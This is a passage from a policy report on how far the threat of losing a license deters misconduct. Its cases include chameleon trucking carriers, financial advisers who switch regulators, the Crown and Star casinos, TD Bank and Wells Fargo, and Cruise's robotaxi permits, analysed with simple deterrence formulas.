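FMCSA adopted GAO's method of matching details and motives, and in February 2016 it began to screen all new applicants, including freight companies. GAO closed all its recommendations as implemented. Ten years later the government still described chameleon carriers as a serious danger. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026), applicants had needed only an email address, a name and a physical address, and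 several thousand registration numbers looked suspicious. The department was promoting a replacement and had reason to make the old system look as bad as possible. Still, matching can only find owners who reuse some of their old details, so it misses those who are careful to change them all.

FMCSA opened the replacement, Motus, to insurers and other supporting firms in December 2025 and to carriers on May 19, 2026. Applicants now have to show government identification and scan their faces, and an outside service checks that the business exists. In February 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced rules that would connect each number to an actual person, after complaining that one individual could get 100 of them. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Rule Proposals Target Chameleon Carriers, CDL Training* reports that carriers would also have to keep a real place of business instead of a mailbox,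 and that FMCSA planned quicker suspensions and revocations.

FMCSA has a lot of old data to clean up. An official told Transport Topics that 18 percent of the 2.2 million letters the agency recently sent to registered users were undeliverable. Some of those companies had probably simply closed. Motus also had technical problems, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports that the agency stopped penalizing carriers for missing two-yearly updates due on or after June 1. Those updates keep names and addresses current, so the pause weakens the records that screening relies on.

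Nobody yet knows whether Motus keeps chameleons out. Repeating GAO's count on applicants from before and after May 2026 would help answer this, but a fall in matches could also mean that owners had learned to change more of their details. A bill before Congress, the *Safety and Accountability in Freight Enforcement Act*, would order a new study of how common chameleons are.

### Advisers who change employers or regulators

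Financial advisers have much more trouble hiding their past than trucking companies do. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-run body that supervises American brokers, publishes their disciplinary records in a free database. An adviser with a bad record cannot start again under a new name, so any return depends on someone who could have looked up the record.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. Roughly half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those had another job in financial services within a year. Only about 28 of every 100 offenders were therefore out of the industry a year later.

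Advisers with a misconduct record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Egan and colleagues found in the published version of the study that about a third of those with records were repeat offenders. The firms that hired them could have seen the risk. Misconduct persisted at some firms while others stayed clean, so an adviser dismissed by a careful firm can keep working if one less careful firm hires them.

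Losing a job is a milder punishment than losing a license, and employers did much of the punishing here. Expulsion by a regulator should have more effect, since no brokerage firm can then hire the adviser. But an American can give financial advice under several different regulators. FINRA supervises brokers, federal and state securities regulators supervise investment advisers, and each state supervises its own insurance agents, who sell products such as annuities to many of the same customers.

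Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, tracked financial advisers across regulatory regimes. A little over a third of those who left the brokerage industry remained under at least one other regime. Advisers were significantly more likely to switch after serious misconduct, and those who switched with a bad record were more likely to offend again. They moved disproportionately to state insurance, the most fragmented regime.

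People change careers for many reasons, so these patterns alone do not show that advisers move to escape discipline. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) comes closer to showing this. It studied rules FINRA proposed in 2018 and 2019 to push brokers with bad records out of the industry. It found that the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's supervision, and that 98 percent of them are now registered with state regulators to sell insurance. Many brokers already hold an insurance license, so many of these may not have needed a new one, but leaving FINRA took away only part of their livelihood. Those who had committed misconduct as brokers continued to have higher rates of it in insurance.

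The policy would have looked successful in FINRA's figures because the worst brokers left. But customers who then bought insurance from those brokers were no safer, and may have been less safe if state regulators watch brokers less closely than FINRA does.

### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a simple form of the problem, an online market where anyone can freely discard a name and take another. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round. Each player can see the history of the other's name but not who is behind it. Players eventually leave and new ones replace them.

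Suppose two honest players earn $1 each in a round. A player who cheats an honest partner earns $2 and the partner loses $1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. If everyone trusts new names and changing names is free, a cheat can earn $2 in every round by taking a new name each time, while an honest player earns $1, so honesty cannot last.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players cheat each new name in its first round and the newcomer accepts this in order to be treated well afterward. A player who cheats for an extra $1 now and then changes names will lose $1 in the next round instead of earning $1. That $2 difference makes cheating unprofitable as long as the player has a better than even chance of still being in the market next round, ignoring the time value of money.

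The penalty also falls on honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats, and some of the value of trade is lost. In the example, a meeting between an established player and a newcomer produces a total of $1 instead of $2. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. It is therefore hard to keep dealings honest when strangers are treated well and anyone can take a new name for free.

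"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" discusses two ways to deal with cheats who return under new names. An entry fee would let established players trust newcomers from the first round, but it would keep out people who expect to earn little. The other option is to give each person a single name that cannot be replaced. An intermediary could issue these names using encryption, so that nobody, including the intermediary, could link a name to its owner. Cheats would then be stuck with their records but could remain anonymous. Motus's face scans serve the same purpose without preserving anonymity.

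New American trucking companies could start work without first passing a safety audit. The audit could come up to 18 months later, and a company that failed it could keep operating if it submitted an acceptable plan to fix the problems.

### Closing the way back

Screening applicants before they start operating is the remedy with the most evidence. Between August 2008 and May 2011, FMCSA checked 5,777 bus companies and household movers. It rejected 1,408, and another 594 withdrew. Screening has an advantage partly because applicants must answer the agency's questions to get in, while an operating company can make the agency prove its case. It also requires few staff. Six specialists did all the checking, and GAO calculated that two or three more could have covered every suspicious freight company. The number of chameleons among the rejected applicants is unknown, since FMCSA also rejected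 companies that failed to answer a letter.

Another 527 movers changed their applications to freight, which FMCSA did not screen at the time, and officials believed some did so to avoid the check. Brokers who moved into insurance did much the same thing. A regulator that bars offenders from only one line of business may mainly be moving them into another.

Shared registries help only if the next employer, regulator, broker or customer uses them. Customers and freight brokers have some reason to. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* reports that DAT, which runs a marketplace for truck loads, built a free tool for checking whether an address or phone number had belonged to a carrier that was shut down. But financial advisers' records were already public when nearly half of those dismissed found new jobs in the industry, because no rule required the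 next employer or regulator to act on those records.

A ban on a person still applies when that person closes one company and opens another. Overdrive's *More teeth in freight fraud enforcement* describes a bill in the House of Representatives that would deny registration to anyone with a felony conviction for theft or fraud in commercial transportation, and would make carriers report a change of owner within 30 days. Convictions are rare, however. Garner-Bunch's *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months* (2026) reports the transportation department's referrals, which included other frauds such as falsified inspection records. GAO's method had flagged more than 1,000 suspicious applicants in a single year. A face scan also can't show whether the applicant will really run the company, so a spouse or cousin with a clean record may still get through. And a ban works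 only in the trades it covers, as FINRA's experience shows.

If the number of licenses is fixed, as with taxi medallions, someone who loses one has to buy another from a current holder, even if the regulator doesn't recognize them. Trucking used to work somewhat like this. Before Congress eased entry in 1980, operating rights were scarce enough that companies bought and sold them. Restoring that scarcity would raise the cost of moving almost everything Americans buy, a large expense for keeping out fewer than 2 percent of applicants.

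An entry fee can substitute for scarcity only if it is large. Without screening, it would take a fee of about $195,000 to deter the truck owner in the earlier example, more than most companies with a handful of trucks could pay. If the regulator also screened applicants and blocked 45 percent of returning owners, starting again would need to cost only about $36,000, including the income lost while waiting.

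## Casinos and banks whose licenses regulators would not revoke

Closing a large casino or bank may eliminate thousands of jobs, cut off customers and reduce tax revenue, whereas federal regulators can order a trucking company with six trucks off the road without much harm to anyone outside it. The owners of a large casino or bank may therefore expect that no government will dare to revoke their license. That expectation would weaken the license as a hostage, even though the owners have a great deal to lose and cannot easily come back under another name.

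### What Crown did in Melbourne

Crown Melbourne runs the only casino in the Australian state of Victoria. In February 2021 an inquiry in neighboring New South Wales reported that Crown had let criminals launder millions of dollars through a subsidiary's bank account. Crown had also worked with "junkets", operators that bring in high-spending gamblers, and some of these operators had links to organized crime. Victoria then set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, under the former judge Ray Finkelstein to decide whether Crown was still fit to hold its license.

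The Victorian Royal Commission's *Overview* lists much more misconduct by Crown. From 2011 Crown cut its casino tax by claiming deductions that its own lawyers thought were wrong or probably wrong, and it hid the true nature of the deductions from the regulator. It had repaid more than A$61.5 million in tax and interest before the Commission reported. Crown also helped wealthy Chinese customers disguise up to A$160 million of gambling money as payments for hotel services, which broke China's currency laws. In October 2016 Chinese police arrested 19 Crown employees for illegally promoting gambling, and 16 went to prison. Executives had received warnings of a crackdown and done nothing to protect the employees. In Melbourne, staff neglected their duties toward people with gambling problems, some of whom told the Commission that gambling had ruined their lives.

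Crown misbehaved even though it had a very profitable license to lose throughout this period. One reason was poor detection. Crown bullied the regulator and gave it false information, and the regulator finished its 2018 review of the license before it had finished investigating the arrests in China. Crown began to reform only after the press reported the money laundering. The law also limited fines to A$1 million, far less than Crown gained from the tax scheme alone, so any serious deterrence had to come from the threat of losing the license.

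### Why the Commission advised against immediate revocation

Finkelstein found Crown unsuitable and thought no other finding was possible, but deciding what to do about it was harder. A 1983 report on whether Victoria should allow casinos had recommended a power to cancel licenses, but warned that the power might be less effective than it looked because canceling a license would harm jobs, tourism and the state's economy.

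Crown's lawyers wrote to the responsible minister that losing the license could let lenders call in about A$420 million of bank debt and could threaten more than 11,000 jobs. In the Victorian Royal Commission's *The path to suitability*, Finkelstein responded with some scorn that these claims were overstated, that Crown had only itself to blame, and that someone would always buy a profitable casino. But the casino would probably close for a while before a new operator took over, and the hotels, restaurants and shops around it would suffer. The Commission also noted that the casino and other gambling services had added A$149 million in direct tourism value to the state's economy in the 2020 financial year.

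The risk of harm to others was one reason to leave Crown its license, but Finkelstein gave more weight to the fact that Crown had replaced its directors and senior managers and seemed able to reform. The Commission therefore recommended giving Crown two years to reform under a special manager, at Crown's expense, who could attend board meetings, inspect every record, and order the directors to act or to stop.

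The existing law offered a stronger remedy, which was to suspend the license and let an outside manager run the casino. The Commission rejected it partly for practical reasons, since Crown owned the surrounding hotels and restaurants, which shared many employees with the casino. It also worried that a suspension would lower Crown's share price and prevent the largest shareholder, a company belonging to James Packer, from selling its 37 percent stake at a reasonable price. This is a strange reason if the license is supposed to deter misconduct. The Commission wanted Packer's company out because its influence had encouraged Crown to put profit first, and a low sale price would have punished the company for that.

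Investors had taken the threat of immediate revocation seriously. Crown's shares rose 11 percent when the government announced that the company would keep its license for now, The Edge Singapore reported. If investors thought that losing the license would halve the value of the shares, the rise implies that they had put the chance of revocation at about one in five. That would be a high value of c, the chance of revocation after detection, but it came after a decade of misconduct and two damning inquiries.

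### How Crown kept the license

Victoria tried to make the remaining threat believable. Under the new law, Crown's license would end automatically unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that the company was suitable again. Officials normally have to act to revoke a license, but here the license would have ended if they did nothing. The Commission also recommended barring lawsuits against the state over its decisions, which would have removed one reason not to carry out the threat.

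The regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), also made plans to hand the casino to another operator if Crown failed, and charged Crown for the planning. The plans addressed the Commission's main worry about revocation, because a replacement operator that is ready to start can keep most of the staff employed.

VGCCC's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024) sets out why Crown passed. The special manager found no sign that the serious failures had continued. Crown had banned junkets, and gamblers on its machines now had to use a card with a preset limit. The investment firm Blackstone had bought the parent company, and Packer's company no longer had a stake. The VGCCC had fined Crown A$250 million, and a federal court had ordered Crown's Melbourne and Perth casinos to pay another A$450 million for breaking money-laundering rules. VGCCC's *Crown Casino* adds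 that the state had raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million.

These changes probably made the casino safer. Their effect on other companies is less clear, because the people who owned Crown during the misconduct could sell their shares and leave. The Commission discussed a British case that raised the same problem. A licensing committee had canceled the licenses of three London gaming clubs, and the owners sold the clubs before their appeal. In a judgment reported in 1982, the Court of Appeal ruled that the new owners' good character had to be taken into account. But it warned that if owners could run a club disgracefully, make a fortune and then sell it with its license, this would "seriously devalue the sanction of cancellation". Williamson objected for the same reason to letting an expelled franchise owner sell to the highest bidder.

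### Star's suspended casinos

New South Wales was stricter with Star, Crown's main Australian competitor. It suspended the license of Star's Sydney casino in October 2022 after an inquiry found the company unsuitable, and appointed an outside manager. The casino stayed open, but Star lost control of it.

Four years later the suspension was still in force. In September 2026 the state's chief casino commissioner, Philip Crawford, told a parliamentary committee that he was satisfied with the management installed under Bally's, an American casino company that had rescued Star financially. *Star Sydney Could Have Its Licence Back Within Weeks, the Regulator Says* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that Crawford wanted the license reinstated. Three weeks later the regulator instead extended the manager's term to June 2027, according to *The Star Sydney Stays Suspended* (Tupikova, 2026). Investors did not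 regard the suspension as a formality, since *Star Entertainment Group sees NSW licence suspension extended* (Mamudi, 2026) reported that Star's shares fell more than 10 percent that day.

Queensland has been more hesitant about Star's Gold Coast casino. It announced a suspension there too, but has repeatedly postponed the start date, most recently to March 31, 2027 (Evans 2026, *The Star Gold Coast casino licence suspension extended again to March 2027*). Renewing the threat every few months may keep a company working on its reforms, but each postponement also suggests that the government would rather not suspend the license.

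### A power over bank charters that regulators had never used

Section 93 of the banking title of the U.S. Code lets federal officials make a similar threat against banks. Congress added this power in 1992, after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had allegedly served dictators and a drug cartel. An earlier bill would have forced regulators to revoke the charter of any bank convicted of money laundering. BankersOnline's *New Bank Secrecy Legislation Passed!* reports that lawmakers defeated that version and the House passed one that left the decision to regulators.

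Under current law, when a national bank is convicted of money laundering, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, must schedule a hearing and give notice that it intends to end the charter. For some related crimes, such as willfully failing to report large cash transactions, the OCC can choose whether to do so. The hearing need not end in revocation. The U.S. Code section *Violation of provisions of chapter* requires the OCC to consider whether senior executives knew of the crime, whether the bank cooperated and improved its controls, and whether local people would lose access to banking.

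By the autumn of 2024, no regulator had used the power Congress created 32 years earlier to revoke a bank's charter after a conviction for money laundering or a related crime, according to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used*. Prosecutors had usually avoided such convictions. In 2012 HSBC, which had let drug cartels launder more than $881 million, paid $1.9 billion and signed an agreement that postponed prosecution as long as it met certain conditions. U.S. Bancorp signed a similar agreement in 2018. Riggs National Bank pleaded guilty to a related crime in 2005, but another bank had already agreed to buy it, and the law exempts buyers who act in good faith.

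Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who had worked at the OCC for 30 years, told American Banker that even a hearing would be very disruptive for a large bank and might harm the wider economy. Depositors with more than the insured amount would have good reason to withdraw their money before the OCC reached a decision.

### TD Bank pleads guilty and keeps its charter

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, came closest to testing the law. For years its executives refused to let the bank's budget grow, even as profits and risks rose. The money this saved was the bank's gain from misconduct, G in the deterrence condition. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that TD did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion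 in total. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

On October 10, 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering, and its holding company pleaded guilty to causing the bank to break monitoring and reporting rules. Prosecutors calculated the criminal fine of about $1.4 billion by taking the legal maximum of $500,000 for each of 3,587 days and subtracting 20 percent for partial cooperation. Forfeited money and regulators' penalties brought the total to about $3.09 billion. TD also had to accept an independent monitor for three years.

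The bank kept its charter, and the choice of charges meant that the OCC did not have to hold a hearing on revoking it. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) argued in a letter to the Justice Department that prosecutors had chosen the charges to produce this result. They charged the bank under the general conspiracy law, which is not on the list of crimes that lead to a hearing. They brought the monitoring and reporting charges against the holding company, which has no bank charter to lose.

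The U.S. Department of Justice replied that it had consulted the OCC and other regulators, and that its rules require prosecutors to consider harm to employees, shareholders and the public. It did not directly answer the accusation that it had picked the charges to avoid a hearing. In *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*, Chopra, then a board member of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), described plea deals of this kind as designed to get around the 1992 law. He drafted a policy under which the FDIC would begin proceedings to end a bank's deposit insurance after any conviction related to money laundering, whatever the exact charge.

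### Why the threat weakens after the misconduct

If a threat to revoke a license works, the holder behaves and the regulator never has to act. If it fails, the regulator has even more reason to forgive than a medical board does, because revocation would also hurt workers, customers and taxpayers. Suppose that closing a casino would cost outsiders $300 million and prevent $200 million of future harm, while a special manager would cost $20 million and prevent $150 million. The regulator will choose the manager, although everyone would have been better off if the owners had believed beforehand that it would close the casino. Owners can foresee this choice, which weakens the threat. Economists call this a commitment problem.

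A regulator that cares enough about its reputation can overcome its reluctance to revoke a license. Revoking one license may be worth the damage if it deters misconduct by many other holders. A medical board could revoke one doctor's license to deter others, with little harm to patients. Victoria has only one casino, so revoking its license would deter only the next operator.

As with doctors, regulators may hesitate more to revoke a valuable license, here because a protected monopoly tends to have many employees and pay a lot of tax. But the monopoly's profits also make it easier to find a new operator, as Finkelstein pointed out. The threat of revocation is weakest where the business depends on something that only the current holder can supply, which would also be a problem for any plan to license the leading AI developers.

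Officials also fear destroying a company by mistake, and they usually have Arthur Andersen in mind. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents. Many clients had already left after the indictment in March. A firm with a felony conviction could not audit public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but that was too late to save the firm.

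To test whether convictions usually have this effect, the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff followed publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010. In a 2013 article, Markoff reported that none had failed because of the conviction. This is good evidence that prosecutors exaggerate the danger of convicting a company. It is weaker evidence about revoking a license, because prosecutors can choose companies and charges so that the license survives, as they did with TD. Andersen was not in the sample because it was a partnership, and losing its right to audit caused much of the damage to the firm.

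Andersen's collapse also reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. Large companies that need a global auditor would find it harder to replace another one, so carrying out the threat once made it less believable to the firms that remained.

### Penalties that regulators are willing to use

A smaller penalty can deter more than revocation if the regulator is much more likely to impose it. The table uses invented figures for a company whose license is worth $1 billion.

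| Penalty | Loss to the owners | Chance of the penalty after detection | Expected loss after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | $1 billion | 2% | $20 million |
| Forced sale at a 20% discount | $200 million | 30% | $60 million |
| Limit on growth | $150 million | 50% | $75 million |
| Fine | $50 million | 90% | $45 million |

The four expected losses total $200 million. If the chance of detection is one half, the owners will still pursue a scheme that earns them more than $100 million. Certain revocation would deter any scheme worth less than $500 million, so the milder penalties recover only part of the deterrent the license could provide.

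The best-known limit on growth is the asset cap the Federal Reserve imposed on Wells Fargo in February 2018, after employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Banking Dive gives the cap as $1.95 trillion. The bank kept its charter, branches and existing customers, but could not grow beyond the cap until the Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025.

By a rough calculation, the cap cost the bank about $24 billion in profits over seven years, assuming it would otherwise have grown by 4 percent a year and earned 1 percent on its assets. Its owners lost less than that, because growth would have required more of their money. If they had to supply $10 for each $100 of new assets and could earn 8 percent on that money elsewhere, the lost profits exceeded a normal return by about $5 billion, and only that excess counts as lost franchise value.

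The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets lasted seven years, partly because it harmed few existing customers. But the Fed relaxed it in April 2020 so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. A partial penalty reduces the commitment problem but does not eliminate it.

The OCC barred TD's American banks from growing beyond their size on September 30, 2024. OCC (2024) also required TD to get the agency's approval before opening branches or entering new markets, and required TD's board to certify, before paying dividends, that the bank was spending enough to fix its problems. If TD misses the deadlines, the OCC may make it shrink by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year of delay. Ten such cuts would roughly halve the bank. Shrinking a bank gradually gives customers time to move and competitors time to take them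 on, so the OCC could do this more easily than close the bank suddenly. However, the cap covers only the American retail business, and Banking Dive notes that TD's other units could keep growing.

Regulators can also take away one activity and leave the rest. Chopra pointed out that proceedings against a bank's deposit insurance may end with a ban on new insured accounts rather than the loss of all insurance. Such limits work best when they remove the line of business that tempted the company, as the ban on junkets did at Crown. They work less well if the company can move the business to another regulator. Banking Dive reports that the OCC let United Texas Bank switch to a national charter while the bank was under an order over its money-laundering controls, on condition that it accept a new order.

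A forced sale keeps the business open but punishes the owners only if they get less than the license was worth before. Governments usually want a quick sale to a respectable buyer at a price that keeps the company sound, which tends to protect the seller. To keep the deterrent, a state could take part of the sale price as a penalty, so that the old owners take a loss while the business stays healthy under the new owner.

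Penalties on a company may not reach executives who leave before a regulator acts. *Former Star Entertainment execs disqualified and ordered to pay penalties* (Dawson, June 2026) reported that two former Star executives, Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin, had been disqualified from managing businesses and ordered to pay penalties. Disqualifying two people does not close a casino or put its staff out of work, so a court has less reason to hold back. By December 2024, prosecutors had charged two TD employees but no senior executives, and the bank had withheld about $2 million in pay, with up to $5.5 million more to follow. Those sums are far smaller than the $3.09 billion the company paid.

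## Cruise loses its California robotaxi permits, 2023

California ordered the driverless cars of Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company, off its roads just 22 days after a serious accident, whereas Victoria had given Crown two years to earn back its casino license. General Motors (GM) owned 80 percent of Cruise, according to Fortune (2024). California suspended Cruise's permits instead of revoking them, but the company never got them back, and GM gave up the robotaxi business less than 14 months after the suspension.

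### What the two permits were worth

A company needs approval from two California agencies to charge for rides in driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and it issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. In August 2026, for example, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a passenger safety plan from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, for areas and a type of vehicle that the DMV had already approved. A company that loses its DMV permit therefore can't charge for rides either.

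Cruise had no license premium in the ordinary sense because it was losing money, costing GM about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023. The permits were valuable because of what investors expected Cruise to earn later. GM had told them that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and a 2021 funding round had valued the company at about $30 billion. That expected value depended on Cruise being among the first to run robotaxis at large scale.

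In August 2023 the Commission let Cruise charge for rides at any hour of the day. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV's only formal power then was to suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV thought either step too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

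### The collision and the missing 20 feet

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise employees summarized the accident for NHTSA in a video call the morning after the crash. They did not mention the dragging, and the part of their video that showed it failed to play. That afternoon the company filed a written report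 that omitted the dragging, although the report was supposed to cover events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, and a second report ten days after the accident also omitted the dragging.

Cruise also met the DMV and the Highway Patrol on October 3, and accounts of what it showed them differ. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. It asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. Cruise later published the findings of an outside review, which said that its staff had played or tried to play the full video in their briefings, but that connection problems kept officials from seeing all of it. In both accounts, nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging.

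### Suspension, review and closure

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately and with no end date. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds: the cars were not safe for public use, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, its acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk, and public safety required immediate action. Because the DMV objected to both the software and the missing information, the case does not show whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had disclosed everything on the first day.

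The DMV could act quickly partly because suspending Cruise's permits would harm few people. Passengers could take a taxi, an Uber or a Waymo instead, and nobody depended on Cruise as Melbourne's hotels and restaurants depended on Crown. San Francisco had wanted tighter limits, and its *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) welcomed the decision. Cruise soon halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country too.

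The law firm Quinn Emanuel finished its outside review for Cruise in January 2024. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the firm found nobody had intentionally misled regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. Some employees had known about the dragging and not passed it on. According to a summary by Luu, Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that said their car had caused the accident, so they told officials about the other driver and left out much else.

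By then Cruise had lost nine senior figures, including its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and had cut 24 percent of its workforce, Carscoops reported. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to influence the investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with the review's finding. Neither document settles what Cruise's employees intended, because Cruise had paid for the review and had good reason to accept the prosecutors' wording to end the case. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met its obligations for three years, much like their agreement with HSBC.

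On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It said that building up the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. GM kept the technology for the driver-assistance system in its own cars.

### The fines beside the investment

The fines were small by comparison. The largest was $1.5 million, which NHTSA imposed in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

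| Consequence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Penalty agreed with the Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 |
| NHTSA fine | $1.5 million |
| Reported settlement with the injured woman | $8 million to $12 million |
| Microsoft's write-down of its minority stake | About $800 million |
| GM's total spending on Cruise since 2016 | More than $10 billion |

GM had spent more than 4,000 times as much on Cruise as the three penalties cost together. That ratio overstates the permit's value, because GM had spent most of the money before the accident and might have given up anyway, since Cruise was expensive to run and Waymo was ahead. Cruise's decision to cut the internal price of its shares by more than half in early 2024 is a better sign of what the suspension cost, although the accident itself and the departures also contributed. Even if the suspension accounted for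 only a tenth of the $10 billion, the loss would be $1 billion, nearly 500 times the penalties.

### Why a valuable permit did not produce an honest report

Cruise had an enormous amount to lose, and the DMV did take its permits away, so L and c in the deterrence condition were both high, yet the omission still happened. One reason may be that the condition works differently for concealment than for ordinary misconduct. Skimping on safety saves a company money, while hiding an accident improves its chance of keeping its permit, so the gain from hiding grows with the value of the permit.

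Suppose an honest report of an accident carries a chance a of losing the permit. Hiding the accident carries a chance d of discovery and then a chance c of losing the permit. The company expects to lose a × L if it reports and d × c × L if it hides, so it reports only when

a < d × c

The permit's value, L, has dropped out of the comparison. Say a company has a 0.2 chance of losing its permit if it reports (a) and a 0.9 chance if it is caught hiding something (c). If the chance of discovery (d) is 0.5, hiding carries a 0.45 chance of losing the permit, so the company reports. If the company thinks d is only 0.2, hiding carries a 0.18 chance, so it keeps quiet whether the permit is worth $1 million or $10 billion. A valuable permit can still make a company drive more carefully, but it doesn't make the company more candid after a crash.

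Cruise had reason to think that *a* was high in October 2023. It had halved its fleet under pressure less than two months earlier, and the DMV's only stronger measures were suspension and revocation. Cruise was also in a hurry, since GM's forecasts assumed rapid expansion and any pause would help Waymo. But the DMV's record suggested that a lost permit might be restored. After a car belonging to the Chinese-American company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, the DMV withdrew the company's permit, then restored it by late 2022 on condition that a driver ride along.

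Misconduct was easier to detect than the reporting rules suggested. Companies had to send the DMV crash reports for cars under a testing permit but not for cars under a deployment permit, and the car in this accident was operating under Cruise's deployment permit. What Cruise showed at the meeting therefore mattered a great deal. But the car had recorded everything, and Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within a day. Anyone planning a cover-up would hardly have done that, so the review's account of haste and confusion is more plausible than a calculated bet. If the people involved were acting in haste and not weighing the penalty, the threat of losing the permits would have done little to deter them.

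Those people may also have had less at stake than the company. An employee who drafted a report that afternoon could lose a job, but not a $10 billion investment. Vogt and other senior managers held shares and had far more to lose, but they were focused on the news coverage. All the employees the company identified as responsible had left by the time of the criminal settlement. The accident is also a single case, and it drew attention because the threat of losing permits failed to secure a full report. Accidents that companies reported fully because they feared for their permits would not have drawn similar attention.

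### Whether rivals became more candid

There is little sign that Cruise's loss of its permits taught other companies to report accidents sooner and more fully. The State Assembly's paper recounts the case at length but describes no change in rivals' reporting. In June 2026, Waymo filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The disclosure was full, but federal law requires companies to report safety defects, so the Cruise case may not have influenced it.

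The evidence on Tesla points the other way. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had filed crash reports months late when the rules allowed only a few days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. But those reports concerned driver-assistance systems in customers' cars, and Tesla had no California deployment permit at risk. A fair test would compare each company's first crash reports with investigators' later findings, for crashes before and after October 2023.

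### California's rules in 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that let it impose milder penalties, like those bank regulators used against Wells Fargo and TD. It can cut a company's fleet, limit its area, hours, road types or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. The DMV must give 30 days' notice of ordinary restrictions but can act at once when it finds an imminent hazard or when a company has misrepresented safety information. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the penalty stays in force meanwhile.

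Milder penalties reduce the expected loss from reporting an accident honestly. If an honest report leads to a fleet cut that causes a tenth of the loss of losing the permit, the expected loss from reporting falls from 0.2 × L to 0.02 × L. Hiding the accident is then worthwhile only if d × c is below 0.02. Milder penalties encourage honesty only if the DMV keeps its harshest penalty for companies that mislead it, which the rules allow but do not require.

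The rules also improve detection. Companies with deployment permits must now send the DMV the same crash reports they send NHTSA, and the DMV can demand supporting video and sensor data. The rules specify recordings from the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise left out what happened afterward, but the DMV may ask for more than the rules list.

Since July 2026 police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no set penalty. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the car, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The California DMV (2026) warns in a memo that a company that fails to do so may lose its permit. The DMV still relies on the company to report itself, because it may have no other way of learning that the notice exists.

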